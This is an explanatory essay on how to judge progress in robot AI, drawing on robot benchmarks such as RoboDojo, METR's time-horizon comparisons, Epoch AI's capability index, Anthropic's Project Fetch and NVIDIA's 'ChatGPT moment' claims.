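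The low scores on open tasks are more surprising, because vision-language-action models are supposed to inherit an understanding of instructions. The robot data contain the necessary skills, such as grasping, but not the specific goals. RT-2 managed something similar with the can and the photograph. The RoboDojo tasks may be harder, or the models may lose some of their general knowledge when trained on so many robot movements.

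The amount of robot data per task is similar, so it doesn't explain the difference between 14% and GEN-1's 99%. RoboDojo provides 20.66 hours of recordings for 34 tasks and some extra scenes, or about 35 minutes per task. The tests differ in other ways. Outsiders chose RoboDojo's tasks to be difficult. Half the attempts at generalisation tasks take place in altered scenes with up to 25 extra objects, and the open tasks come without any demonstrations. The robot also has to deal with simulated friction and contact. GEN-1 may well be better than Xiaomi's model, but these two scores are not enough to establish that.

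RoboDojo's real-robot tests would be a fairer check. They provide 17.91 hours of recordings for 18 tasks, almost exactly the hour per task in Generalist's claim. A company can take part remotely without handing over its model, but it must publish the model and the code to get a verified place on the leaderboard.

### How a chatbot came to lead a robot benchmark

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and promoted it for computer use, among other things. One of OpenAI's robotics staff soon connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good. Other users had it slice cucumbers and drive a car around a parking lot. For a short time, it had the highest average score on RoboDojo's simulated tasks, above π0.5 and other models built specifically for robots.

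The result was a surprise because language models had been so bad at controlling robots directly. In July, Anthropic had tested several of them on LIBERO, a common benchmark for a simulated arm. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 86% for MolmoAct, a specialised model. Language models did far better when they could call on a vision-language-action model and decide whether to accept its movements, but the pair still did worse overall than the specialised model alone. Pairs with older language models lost most of the specialised model's performance, while pairs with the best recent ones nearly matched it and did better on tasks that it couldn't do by itself.

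The newsletter Understanding Robots looked at Astra's RoboDojo results task by task. Astra did very well on tasks that need simple handling and some knowledge, which the newsletter calls "book smarts". One such task is arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra struggled with precise handling. The best specialised models were stronger there, but they failed when the meaning of an instruction changed.

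This profile won because of how RoboDojo computes its average. Suppose a specialised model scores 27 points on precision and 4 on open tasks, about what Xiaomi's model scored with partial credit. A general model that scores 0 and 60 on those categories, and the same on the other three, would finish 5.8 points ahead overall despite being unable to do any precise work. Categories also count equally despite differing in size, so each of the six memory tasks has twice the weight of each of the twelve generalisation tasks. Another model might have led if RoboDojo had included just a few more tasks of the kind that Astra found hard. RoboDojo has since separated systems like Astra from specialised robot models on its simulation leaderboard.

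Astra was still a real improvement over earlier language models. Robocurve, a Y Combinator-backed start-up that builds robot tests, had several models try to put a block in a bowl. Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded in 5% of attempts and Astra in 95%.

Speed is a bigger obstacle. Astra stops for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. In a test by Robocurve, another language model, Claude Opus 5, took seven minutes to complete Generalist's covered-bowl task, which takes a specialised model seven seconds. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks that one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts it, because such a model reacts slowly to sudden changes and is too big to run on the robot. A robot that depends on a remote model also needs a backup for when the connection fails.

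A November 2026 test of simulated humanoids shows the same strengths and weaknesses in newer language models. They had become much better at directing a robot, but grasping was still a weakness. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the September version. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without touching the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack. When they moved a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms without using the fingers.

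### Why robot scores are hard to compare

A robot model can look competent on one benchmark and nearly useless on another. Xiaomi published the following average success rates for two models on four simulated benchmarks.

| Benchmark | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 kitchen tasks) | 62.1% | 74.5% |
| VLABench (language and common sense) | 48.1% | 59.1% |
| RoboCasa365 (50 kitchen tasks) | 16.9% | 57.4% |
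| RoboDojo (42 tasks) | 6.9% | 13.9% |

Xiaomi's model is ahead each time, by 7 to about 40 percentage points. Averages also hide differences within a benchmark. On RoboCasa365, the Xiaomi model succeeded at 80.2% of attempts at single actions it had trained on, but at only 32.1% when it had to combine actions in new ways. π0.5 succeeded at 1.2% of attempts at these new combinations.

A single figure for what robots can do may mislead, because success rates depend on the task. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for the 88% failure rate, while Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts. These figures don't conflict, because the first covers a broad set of household tasks and the second covers a task the company worked on specifically.

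Real-world tests avoid doubts about the simulator but take a lot of work. Somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, and robots overheat or break. The start-up Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials of Astra and a rival model on six robots. At that pace, the 2,100 attempts in RoboDojo's simulated test would take about 20 days.

Most real-world tests therefore use few trials, so chance has a large effect on the results. RoboDojo's real-robot tests use ten trials per task. If two robots have true success rates of 50% and 70% on a task, the worse robot will do at least as well as the better one in about a quarter of ten-trial comparisons. Averaging over all 18 tasks reduces the effect of chance on the overall score, but doesn't help in judging a particular skill.

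Small differences in the set-up also matter. Chen and colleagues mount cameras, lamps and robot arms at fixed positions on a standard frame. Before each trial, the operator moves the objects until they match a transparent picture of the correct layout, laid over the live camera image. Three people then score each recording without knowing which model controlled the robot. This makes the results comparable, but a robot that does well on the standard frame may still fail in a cluttered kitchen. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every floor but tripped on one thick, rough carpet.

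The software around a model can make as much difference as the model, and a leaderboard that lists only model names doesn't show this. Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright using two versions of the control software. With the first, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With the second, which let it adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded every time and typically took four minutes. The average cost of computation fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt.

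Another approach is to compare robots in pairs, as RoboArena does. Volunteers run two models on the same task and report which did better, and a rating system borrowed from chess turns the reports into a ranking. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends such tournaments because they need fewer expensive trials, and because varied tasks make it harder to tune a model to the test. In the usual version, a model with rating A should beat one with rating B with probability

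1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The rating shows only which model is better, and the top model could still fail at most tasks. Volunteers can also distort the results. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that signed up to judge models on RoboArena but often left the assigned evaluations unfinished. RoboDojo tries to prevent another kind of cheating by checking each submitted model on layouts that its developers have not seen.

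Even a fairly measured score is a poor guide to how a robot will do on tasks outside the test, because companies often tune a robot for one job. At the robot games in Beijing in August 2026, the robots that ran the 100 metres faster than any human has ran into a barrier after the finish instead of slowing down, and one caught fire. The abilities of language models are easier to summarise because their developers mostly pursue the same goals, such as skill at programming, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Robotics has no comparable overall measure, and the companies with the most impressive videos have mostly stayed off the public leaderboards.

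## Does success in one domain predict success in another?

Since robotics has no overall measure of progress to extrapolate, many people base their forecasts for it on what happened in other domains. Their argument has three premises:

1. One method, deep learning, solved speech recognition, image recognition and language.
2. These domains differ from each other as much as they differ from robotics.
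3. A method that has solved several very different problems will probably solve the next one.

If all of this is true, deep learning will probably solve robotics too.

In general terms, deep learning is one method across these domains. But each domain also needed some design work of its own, such as the transformer for language, and robotics presumably will too.

The claim about differences is weaker. Sounds, pictures and sentences have a lot in common as machine learning problems, even though they seem very different to a person. In each case, people had already recorded huge numbers of examples and a wrong output did little harm, but robotics has neither advantage.

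### Sutton and Amodei

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives the best defence of the argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that take advantage of computation eventually work best, by a large margin. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a domain into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes those programs.

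Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognisers won a competition against systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers abandoned hand-designed features.

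Sutton's argument is better than a list of successes because it gives a reason to expect more of them. But he only compares two ways of working on a problem. His cases suggest that learned robot controllers will eventually overtake hand-engineered ones, which even Goldberg accepts. They don't show when this will happen, or that either kind will be good enough to use in a kitchen.

Sutton's argument from the falling cost of computation also applies less well to robots. Cheaper computation lets a chess or Go program play more practice games, but it helps a robot learn only if simulated practice or existing recordings can replace physical trials.

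Dario Amodei of Anthropic reached a similar view before Sutton's essay appeared, in a document titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates it to 2017, when language models were one of several lines of research, alongside robotics and game playing. He restated the view in 2026 in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He holds that clever new techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter much: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a goal the model can keep improving on, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable.

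Amodei's main evidence is the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's first two GPT models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 trained on a broad collection of web pages and began to generalise. Given a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen, for example, it could continue the pattern, roughly as a simple statistical regression would. Amodei expects that enough variety in training tasks will make reinforcement learning generalise too. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks.

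Amodei has a financial interest in being right, but his hypothesis is narrower than the argument people often draw from it. Two of his seven factors are the quantity and breadth of data, which robotics lacks. It therefore predicts that robots will succeed if they get enough varied data, but doesn't predict whether anybody can supply it.

It is also possible to accept Sutton's lesson and doubt today's models. In the same interview, Patel describes Sutton himself as unconvinced by large language models. In Patel's paraphrase, a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and special practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei agrees that models need far more examples than people do, and calls this a puzzle. He suspects it doesn't matter, because models start from random weights and their training has to do some of what evolution did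 for the human brain.

### Are all learning problems alike?

Narayanan, who questioned the evidence for Moravec's paradox, had already criticised this way of thinking with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, written around 2022. They describe a "central dogma" of deep learning, which holds that a new problem requires only a set of training examples because the same networks and training procedures will work for it. They think this dogma leads researchers to neglect the differences between perception, judgement and predictions about people's lives. Someone who has seen deep learning transcribe speech may then expect it to predict crime or job performance, where it barely beats simple statistics.

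One reply to Sutton is that chess and Go have clear rules and a clear winner, and tasks such as object recognition are narrow and have agreed answers. By contrast, in one study of car financing, a team of data scientists struggled even to define what their model should predict. In domains like this, the people who know the business have to help frame the problem, not just label data.

Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that machine learning researchers call a problem solved once a program does well in the laboratory. They think researchers learned to do this because the field's first large markets were advertising and recommendations, where a mistake does almost no harm. Most engineers expect five or ten years between a successful prototype and a mass-market product, because cases that nobody planned for keep turning up.

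Only part of this critique applies to robots. People can usually agree on whether a shirt is folded, so handling objects has clear answers, unlike car financing. The complaint about products applies much better, as Waymo's 15 years show. Narayanan and Kapoor also treated success in language as limited to narrow tasks. That was fair for most language software at the time, but it soon stopped being true.

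They concede more than their title suggests. They agree that neural networks worked in the end after decades of neglect, that expert knowledge often proved less useful than people had thought, and that researchers got a long way simply by making networks bigger. But they argue that a community with this history will tend to dismiss every new doubt, including the correct ones.

### Performance and competence

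Brooks objects to a different inference, from what a system has done, which he calls performance, to what it can do more broadly, which he calls competence. His fullest account is *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we assume she can also explain how to pay on the bus. We are usually right, because people who have one of these abilities tend to have the other. Similarly, somebody who can tell that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park also knows what shape a Frisbee is, whether a person can eat one and whether a three-month-old can play. The captioning programs of 2017 could produce the same description, but Brooks wrote that they had "no chance" of answering such questions.

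Brooks had already applied this to robots in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). He discusses a network that correctly labelled a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy but was useless for telling a robot where to reach to pick the baby up, or where to hold a bottle to feed it.

One reply is that similar doubts about language turned out to be wrong. Chatbots that accept pictures now answer Brooks's Frisbee questions with ease. In the longer original version of his essay, Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first course. Five years later, language models were writing simple programs in clear Python. In a piece for the website Edge, he also doubted that a translation program had any deep understanding of a news story about a terrorist attack, including of who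 would mourn and who would feel they had achieved their goals. Current chatbots can discuss both, whether or not they understand them.

Brooks correctly described the systems of his time, but his examples were a poor guide to later systems because the narrowness came largely from narrow training. When developers trained much larger models on much broader data, many of the missing abilities appeared together. This is a good reason not to treat the limits of current robots as limits of the method.

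The mistaken doubts about language add little to the argument that success in one domain predicts success in another. They proved wrong because deep learning succeeded at language, so anyone who lists both the success and the mistaken doubts is counting one event twice. People also tend to remember the doubts that proved wrong. Those who doubted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis in 2020 were right, and so were those who doubted that a large dataset would reveal how a child's life would turn out. Brooks pointed out in 2015 that many researchers had been sure backpropagation had no future. They were wrong, he wrote, but it would not have been surprising if they had been right.

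His warning that abilities found together in people may not occur together in machines also still holds for robots. Almost anyone who can match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition can load a dishwasher, but language models reached that level in mathematics while still doing badly at loading dishwashers.

### An example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much we can learn from past successes. Suppose hypothesis A is that deep learning works in any domain with probability 0.9. Hypothesis B is that it works with probability 0.9 where data are plentiful, but only 0.2 where they are scarce. Someone who considers A and B equally likely then learns that deep learning has succeeded in speech, images and language, all of which had plentiful data.

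Under either hypothesis, the probability of three such successes is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well can't favour one of them, so the odds stay even. The forecast for a domain with scarce data is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

It would still be 0.55 after thirty successes in data-rich domains.

The successes do count against the view, common before 2009, that deep learning hardly works anywhere. Call this hypothesis C, and suppose that under it the probability of success is 0.1 in every domain. If A, B and C start out equally likely, the forecast probability of success in a data-poor domain is 0.40. Three successes all but eliminate C and raise that forecast to 0.55. They raise the forecast for another data-rich domain from 0.63 to 0.90. Success in speech, images and language therefore justified more optimism about robotics, but much less than it did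 about domains with plenty of data.

To tell A from B, we need results from domains where data are scarce. The table starts from A and B at even odds.

| Result where data are scarce | Probability of A | Forecast for the next such domain |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 55% |
| One success | 82% | 77% |
| One failure | 11% | 28% |
| One success and one failure | 36% | 45% |

The last row may be closest to what happened, since AlphaFold succeeded with fairly little data and the Fragile Families teams failed. Neither case isolates the effect of the amount of data, because the information in each example also mattered.

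A domain can also stop being short of data. Let q be the probability that robot data become plentiful. If A and B are equally likely, the forecast becomes 0.55 + 0.35q, which is about 0.73 if q is one half. Which hypothesis is right then matters less than whether companies can collect the data. All of these figures are for robots working at some point, with no date attached, so they are of limited use to anyone planning for the next five years.

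### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has measured how the pace of progress differs between domains. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Its original study covered only software and research tasks, where the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the analysis to nine existing benchmarks.

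METR ran almost no new tests. It took published scores and estimates of how long each task takes a person, and assumed that longer tasks are harder in a regular way. Leaving out an adjustment for lucky guesses, the probability that a model completes a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t))),

where h is the model's time horizon and β describes how strongly length affects difficulty. When t equals h, p is one half. With β = 0.6, the average in METR's original study, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed this value of β and looked for the h that would produce the score.

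| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving system | Calculated by a separate method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Progress was exponential or faster in every domain where METR could measure a trend, but the rates were very different. Tesla's system improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows only 2.3-fold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

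Driving was the only physical domain in the study, and its progress was the slowest. Hypothesis B would predict slow progress in physical work, but a car company with a large fleet has plenty of recordings, so the slow pace may be due more to rare situations than to the amount of data. The driving result also covers only one company's product, and METR had no horizon for robots that handle objects.

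METR warns that any single result is noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and for one set of mathematics problems, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated the times by timing himself. Benchmark tasks also take little effort to run and score, which makes them easier to train for than real work, and people may tend to build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. Video length hardly affected difficulty. One model answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and still got 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

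A time horizon can be almost meaningless outside its domain, depending on which tasks are used to measure it. Epoch AI cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that gives chess computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days. The required reliability matters just as much. When Epoch AI wrote, the best model had a horizon of about an hour on software tasks at 50% success, but only about 15 minutes at 80%. A rough extrapolation puts the horizon below one minute at 99%, and a factory or household robot would need a success rate near 99%.

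### What happened to computer use

Computer use was the main example of a domain that had fallen far behind. The median task in the OSWorld benchmark takes a person about 112 seconds. People complete about 72% of the tasks, while the best system in spring 2025 completed 42.5%. METR had only two benchmarks with such short time horizons, this one and a similar one for websites, so it could not tell whether lagging domains would catch up or get stuck.

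In this case the models caught up. The best score of 2025 was 72.6%, about the same as the human figure. Progress was fast, but Epoch AI had expected more than 85% by the end of that year.

If all OSWorld tasks were of the same typical length, the rise from 42.5% to 72.6% would, under METR's formula, roughly correspond to the time horizon growing from two minutes to eight. That growth took eight months, so the horizon doubled about every four months, much like the rate for software. Because software horizons were growing during the same months, computer use may have reached the human score on this test without its time horizon getting any closer to that of software.

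A model can score poorly in a new domain because it lacks one skill, even if it has much of the ability the domain requires. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with whether a model knows how to do the job. Inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation, since models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure as text. The vision-language-action models that followed RT-2 add movement to what a model has learned from the web, on the bet that movement is the main skill missing in robotics.

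The comparison with robots is limited, because models can practise on a virtual computer almost as easily as on mathematics problems. Tesla could not reset a road to repeat a situation, and its system improved much more slowly.

### Why test scores rise together

Models that do well on one test generally do well on others, including tests in different domains. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The median across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on a test in another category almost as well as on a test in the same category.

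This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to put models on a single scale even when their scores come from different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and finds the values that best reproduce the published scores. A single capability number per model fits the scores well.

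Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why scores in different domains rise together, which it calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers fund progress on all of them at once. The scores would look much the same either way. Suppose that three yearly models score 20, 40 and 60 in coding and 30, 50 and 70 in translation. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even if separate teams using separate data produced all the gains.

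The evidence for the contingent world is modest. In Epoch AI's analysis of the scores, the common factor accounted for about half of the variation. A much smaller factor separated models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it, with several OpenAI models at the other. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer tasks, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI notes that this second factor is barely distinguishable from chance.

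Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares the pattern with general intelligence in people, who also tend to score well on one mental test if they score well on others. Among eight benchmarks, all 28 pairs were positively correlated. On a set of four tests, the common factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so the decline could be due to chance. A decline would make sense, though, if training aimed at mathematics improves mathematics more than factual recall.

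Krakauer also explains why the comparison with people is imperfect. Unlike the people psychologists test, each new model is designed to improve on the last. Language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Both facts would produce correlated scores even without a single ability behind them.

The greater problem for robotics is that nearly all the tests in the index consist of text, code, pictures or simulated computer tasks. The common factor therefore shows that digital abilities improve together, but it can't show whether a robot's grip improves with them. Handling objects is an extreme example of a task that is trivial for people but hard for AI. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that a single scale of difficulty can't represent tests of this kind.

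Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on a test unlike anything in the training data also follow the common factor. Robot tests come close to this, and their results so far are mixed. Newer language models have improved much more at directing a robot than at grasping. The general ability measured by digital tests seems to extend to the parts of a robot's job that resemble digital tasks.

### Does better coding speed up robotics?

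Progress in software could also help robotics without any general ability, because robots run on software. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* tested this with eight employees who had little experience with robots. The organisers randomly divided them into two teams of four, gave each team a four-legged robot, and asked them to make the robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude.

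The teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller. Next they had to connect their own computers to the robot, read its camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, the robot had to find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

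Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where online instructions were often wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest connection method too early and eventually needed a hint. Once connected, it was faster than the team with Claude at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position, though its program was harder to use. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The team with Claude came closer, but its detector looked for a green ball and at first failed when the ball lay on green artificial grass.

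A comparison of two teams on one day can't establish how large the advantage was. The participants were used to working with Claude, which probably put the team without it at a greater disadvantage. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

A follow-up, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, could do most of the work alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The table gives the total time for the four tasks that both human teams had completed.

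| Who did the work | Time | Lines of code in the whole experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

The model was about 19 times faster than the better team. Its predecessor from ten months earlier could not do these tasks alone, because it had trouble even connecting to the robot. Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve its models at robotics, so the gain came from general progress, most of it probably in coding.

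The model still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and tried to knock it home, but controlled the push badly. A person with a handheld controller sees the ball roll off course, works out how the last push caused this and adjusts the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current models could do the same with more time and better supporting software. They did not test whether a model can design low-level control of a robot's joints.

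The November 2026 test of simulated humanoids showed the same division between steering a robot and handling objects. Better software can still help with physical tasks. For example, Robocurve's improved control software helped Astra stand bottles upright.

The overall speedup that robotics gets from faster coding depends on how much of the work is coding. Suppose programming takes half of the time on a robotics project, and a model makes that half 20 times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/20 = 0.525 of the original time, which makes it about 1.9 times as fast. If programming takes a fifth of the time, the project is only about 1.2 times as fast, because people still have to record demonstrations, run physical trials and repair broken robot hands. Coding models could shorten some of that work too, such as by building better simulators, but neither round of Project Fetch tested this.

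## How should one judge how far a new AI capability will reach?

Anthropic reported its model's successes and failures with the robot. Most announcements report only a success, so readers have to work out for themselves how far it extends. Forecasters would have caught many of their earlier mistakes by asking six questions. The table shows how the answers should change a forecast for tasks the announcement does not cover.

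| Question | Expect more if | Expect less if |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the system do, and how often did it succeed? | Somebody counted every attempt, including the failures | There is only a video or a best score |
| Did the test use unseen cases? | The objects, places or problems were new to the developers too | The cases closely resembled the training data |
| How much help did the system have? | The same model and software handled many tasks | Engineers tuned it for this task, or people stepped in |
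| Where did the training data come from? | The next domain has a similar source | Somebody would have to create the data |
| Who or what checks the answer? | A program or a quick measurement can do it, in the next domain too | Checking takes experts or slow experiments |
| What reliability does real use require? | Errors are cheap or easy to undo | One error does damage or stops the work |

A robot that succeeds in ten out of ten attempts may still be unreliable, since one with a true success rate of only 74% would do that about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate below 99% with the same confidence, a developer needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. A first success may also mean very little. *Toward Better AI Milestones* gives the example of a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. The book met the description "first published book by a computer", but it interested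 people only because a computer had written it.

A success rate is more useful when converted into failures per shift. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A working factory is a much better test than a laboratory. But if the robot handles a part every ten seconds, it handles 2,880 in an eight-hour shift and gets about 115 of them wrong. That may be fine if a missed part comes round again, but not if the wrong part ends up in a car. The figure also covers only sorting, so it should barely change a forecast for assembling the parts.

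The available data and the ease of checking results mostly determine how soon a capability will appear in a new domain. The reliability users need determines how much longer it will take to become a product, which in Waymo's case was 15 years. If engineers tuned a system heavily for one task, a forecaster can become more optimistic about that task without changing the forecast for similar ones.

### Turning the answers into dates

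Erdil argues that the right way to forecast depends on whether AI can already do the task at all. If it can do the task a little, extending the trend in its scores is often reliable. If it can't, there is no useful trend to extend, and a forecaster has to consider how difficult the task is, how much data exists and how many resources automatic scoring would take. He gives an example of a misleading extrapolation from the economist Robin Hanson, who asked AI experts in 2012 how far the field had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. Extending their answers put human-level AI a century or more away.

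Reasoning from difficulty leaves a very wide range of possible dates, as Erdil's estimate from March 2025 shows. He assumed that the computation needed to discover a learning method as good as the brain's lies between what developers had already used and the most that evolution could have used. Developers would cover about three of the at least 15 powers of ten in that gap by 2030, which gives them a roughly 20% chance of discovering such a method by then. He halved this to allow for mistakes in the argument, then said the true figure should be significantly higher than 10% because developers have options that evolution lacked. The estimate also depends on the upper limit he chose.

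A useful forecast names an event that other people can check and gives several dates. For a household robot, the event could be the laundry test from *Toward Better AI Milestones*. The robot has to do the laundry in several real homes that neither it nor its developers have seen. It may ask the owner where things are, as a house-sitter would. Someone might give this a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2045. (The numbers only illustrate the form.)

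If no robot has passed by the end of 2028, the chance of success by the end of 2032 falls to

(0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.44,

even if nothing else has changed. Now suppose an independent group reports that a robot did the laundry in half of the unseen homes it visited, and that such a report is three times as likely if the milestone is less than four years away as it is otherwise. The odds rise from 0.44 : 0.56 to 1.33 : 0.56, which is a probability of about 71%.

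It helps to write down in advance which signs would change a forecast, because almost any news can look like confirmation afterwards. For this forecast, the date should move earlier if robots start doing tasks they have no recordings of, or if owners can set them up without an engineer. It should move later if success rates still drop sharply in each new home, or if much larger datasets stop improving them.

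### Has robotics had its "ChatGPT moment"?

In a press release on 5 January 2026, NVIDIA (2026), the leading maker of AI chips, quoted Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, as saying, "The ChatGPT moment for robotics is here." He added that models that understand the real world, reason and plan actions were making new applications possible. The company was launching AI models, simulation software and a small computer for robots, and showing machines its partners had built. A legal notice at the end lists the ChatGPT claim among forward-looking statements, which the company does not guarantee.

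Huang made the same claim that day for "physical AI", his company's term for AI that acts in the real world. According to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), he named robotaxis as one of the first uses to benefit. The narrator of a video in his keynote said more cautiously that the moment was "nearly here", as the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026) shows, though Fortune (2026) attributes these words to Huang. The narrator added that real-world training data is slow and costly to collect, and that there is never enough. Huang himself called it "quite scarce". A year earlier, he had said that the moment was "around the corner".

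The press release doesn't define a "ChatGPT moment" or give success rates for robots, so the other questions are hard to answer from it. Fortune notes that models like the one behind ChatGPT had already existed for several years, and that ChatGPT's success owed much to how people could use it. LongPort's *NVIDIA Robotics Head* reports something closer to a test from Deepu Talla, who runs robotics at NVIDIA. He credits ChatGPT's success to two things: it could do many tasks without special training, and anyone could use it without learning how. He thinks robotics still needs breakthroughs in both. Accordingly, Drew's *Nvidia Robotics Chief* reports his view that AI agents will bring about the moment as a prediction, not as a claim that it has happened.

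The moment had not arrived by Talla's standard, because even GEN-1, among the most impressive robot models of 2026, needed about an hour of robot recordings for each task. NVIDIA proposes to address the shortage of data by generating more by computer, but this has so far helped more with walking than with handling objects.

NVIDIA's work on cars also shows how much engineering high reliability takes. Huang said in the keynote that the company's new driving model is trained end to end, from camera images to steering, but that nobody can be sure in advance that such a model is perfectly safe. The car therefore has a second, conventional driving system, which took six or seven years to build. Another program switches to the conventional system when its confidence in the learned model is low. A household robot would need a similar backup for situations its model can't handle, but nobody has a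 conventional program that can tidy a kitchen.

The announcement should therefore hardly change a forecast for robots. It does show that better tools are available, which could help many developers at once. But NVIDIA sells chips and software to companies trying to build robots, so it earns money whether or not they succeed.

Huang made a prediction in March that is easier to check. eWeek's *The Most Important Thing Jensen Huang Said at GTC 2026* (2026) quotes him as expecting robots that are "extremely, extremely good" in three years, or by March 2029. Someone would still have to define "extremely good", and the laundry test would be one reasonable choice.

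Sandesh Patnam, an investor in technology companies, replied to Huang in Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet*. He argues that the first 90% of a self-driving car came fairly quickly, but the last 10% gets increasingly hard and expensive. He expects robots that learn from recorded human movements to take years, if not decades, to become reliable. He prefers models that learn from internet video to predict what will happen next, and says some companies get results this way with 10 hours of demonstrations instead of 100,000. He names no company and gives no success rate, so this claim should not change a forecast much either.

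### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying out the controls. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results for Astra on unpublished games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and controls what it remembers.

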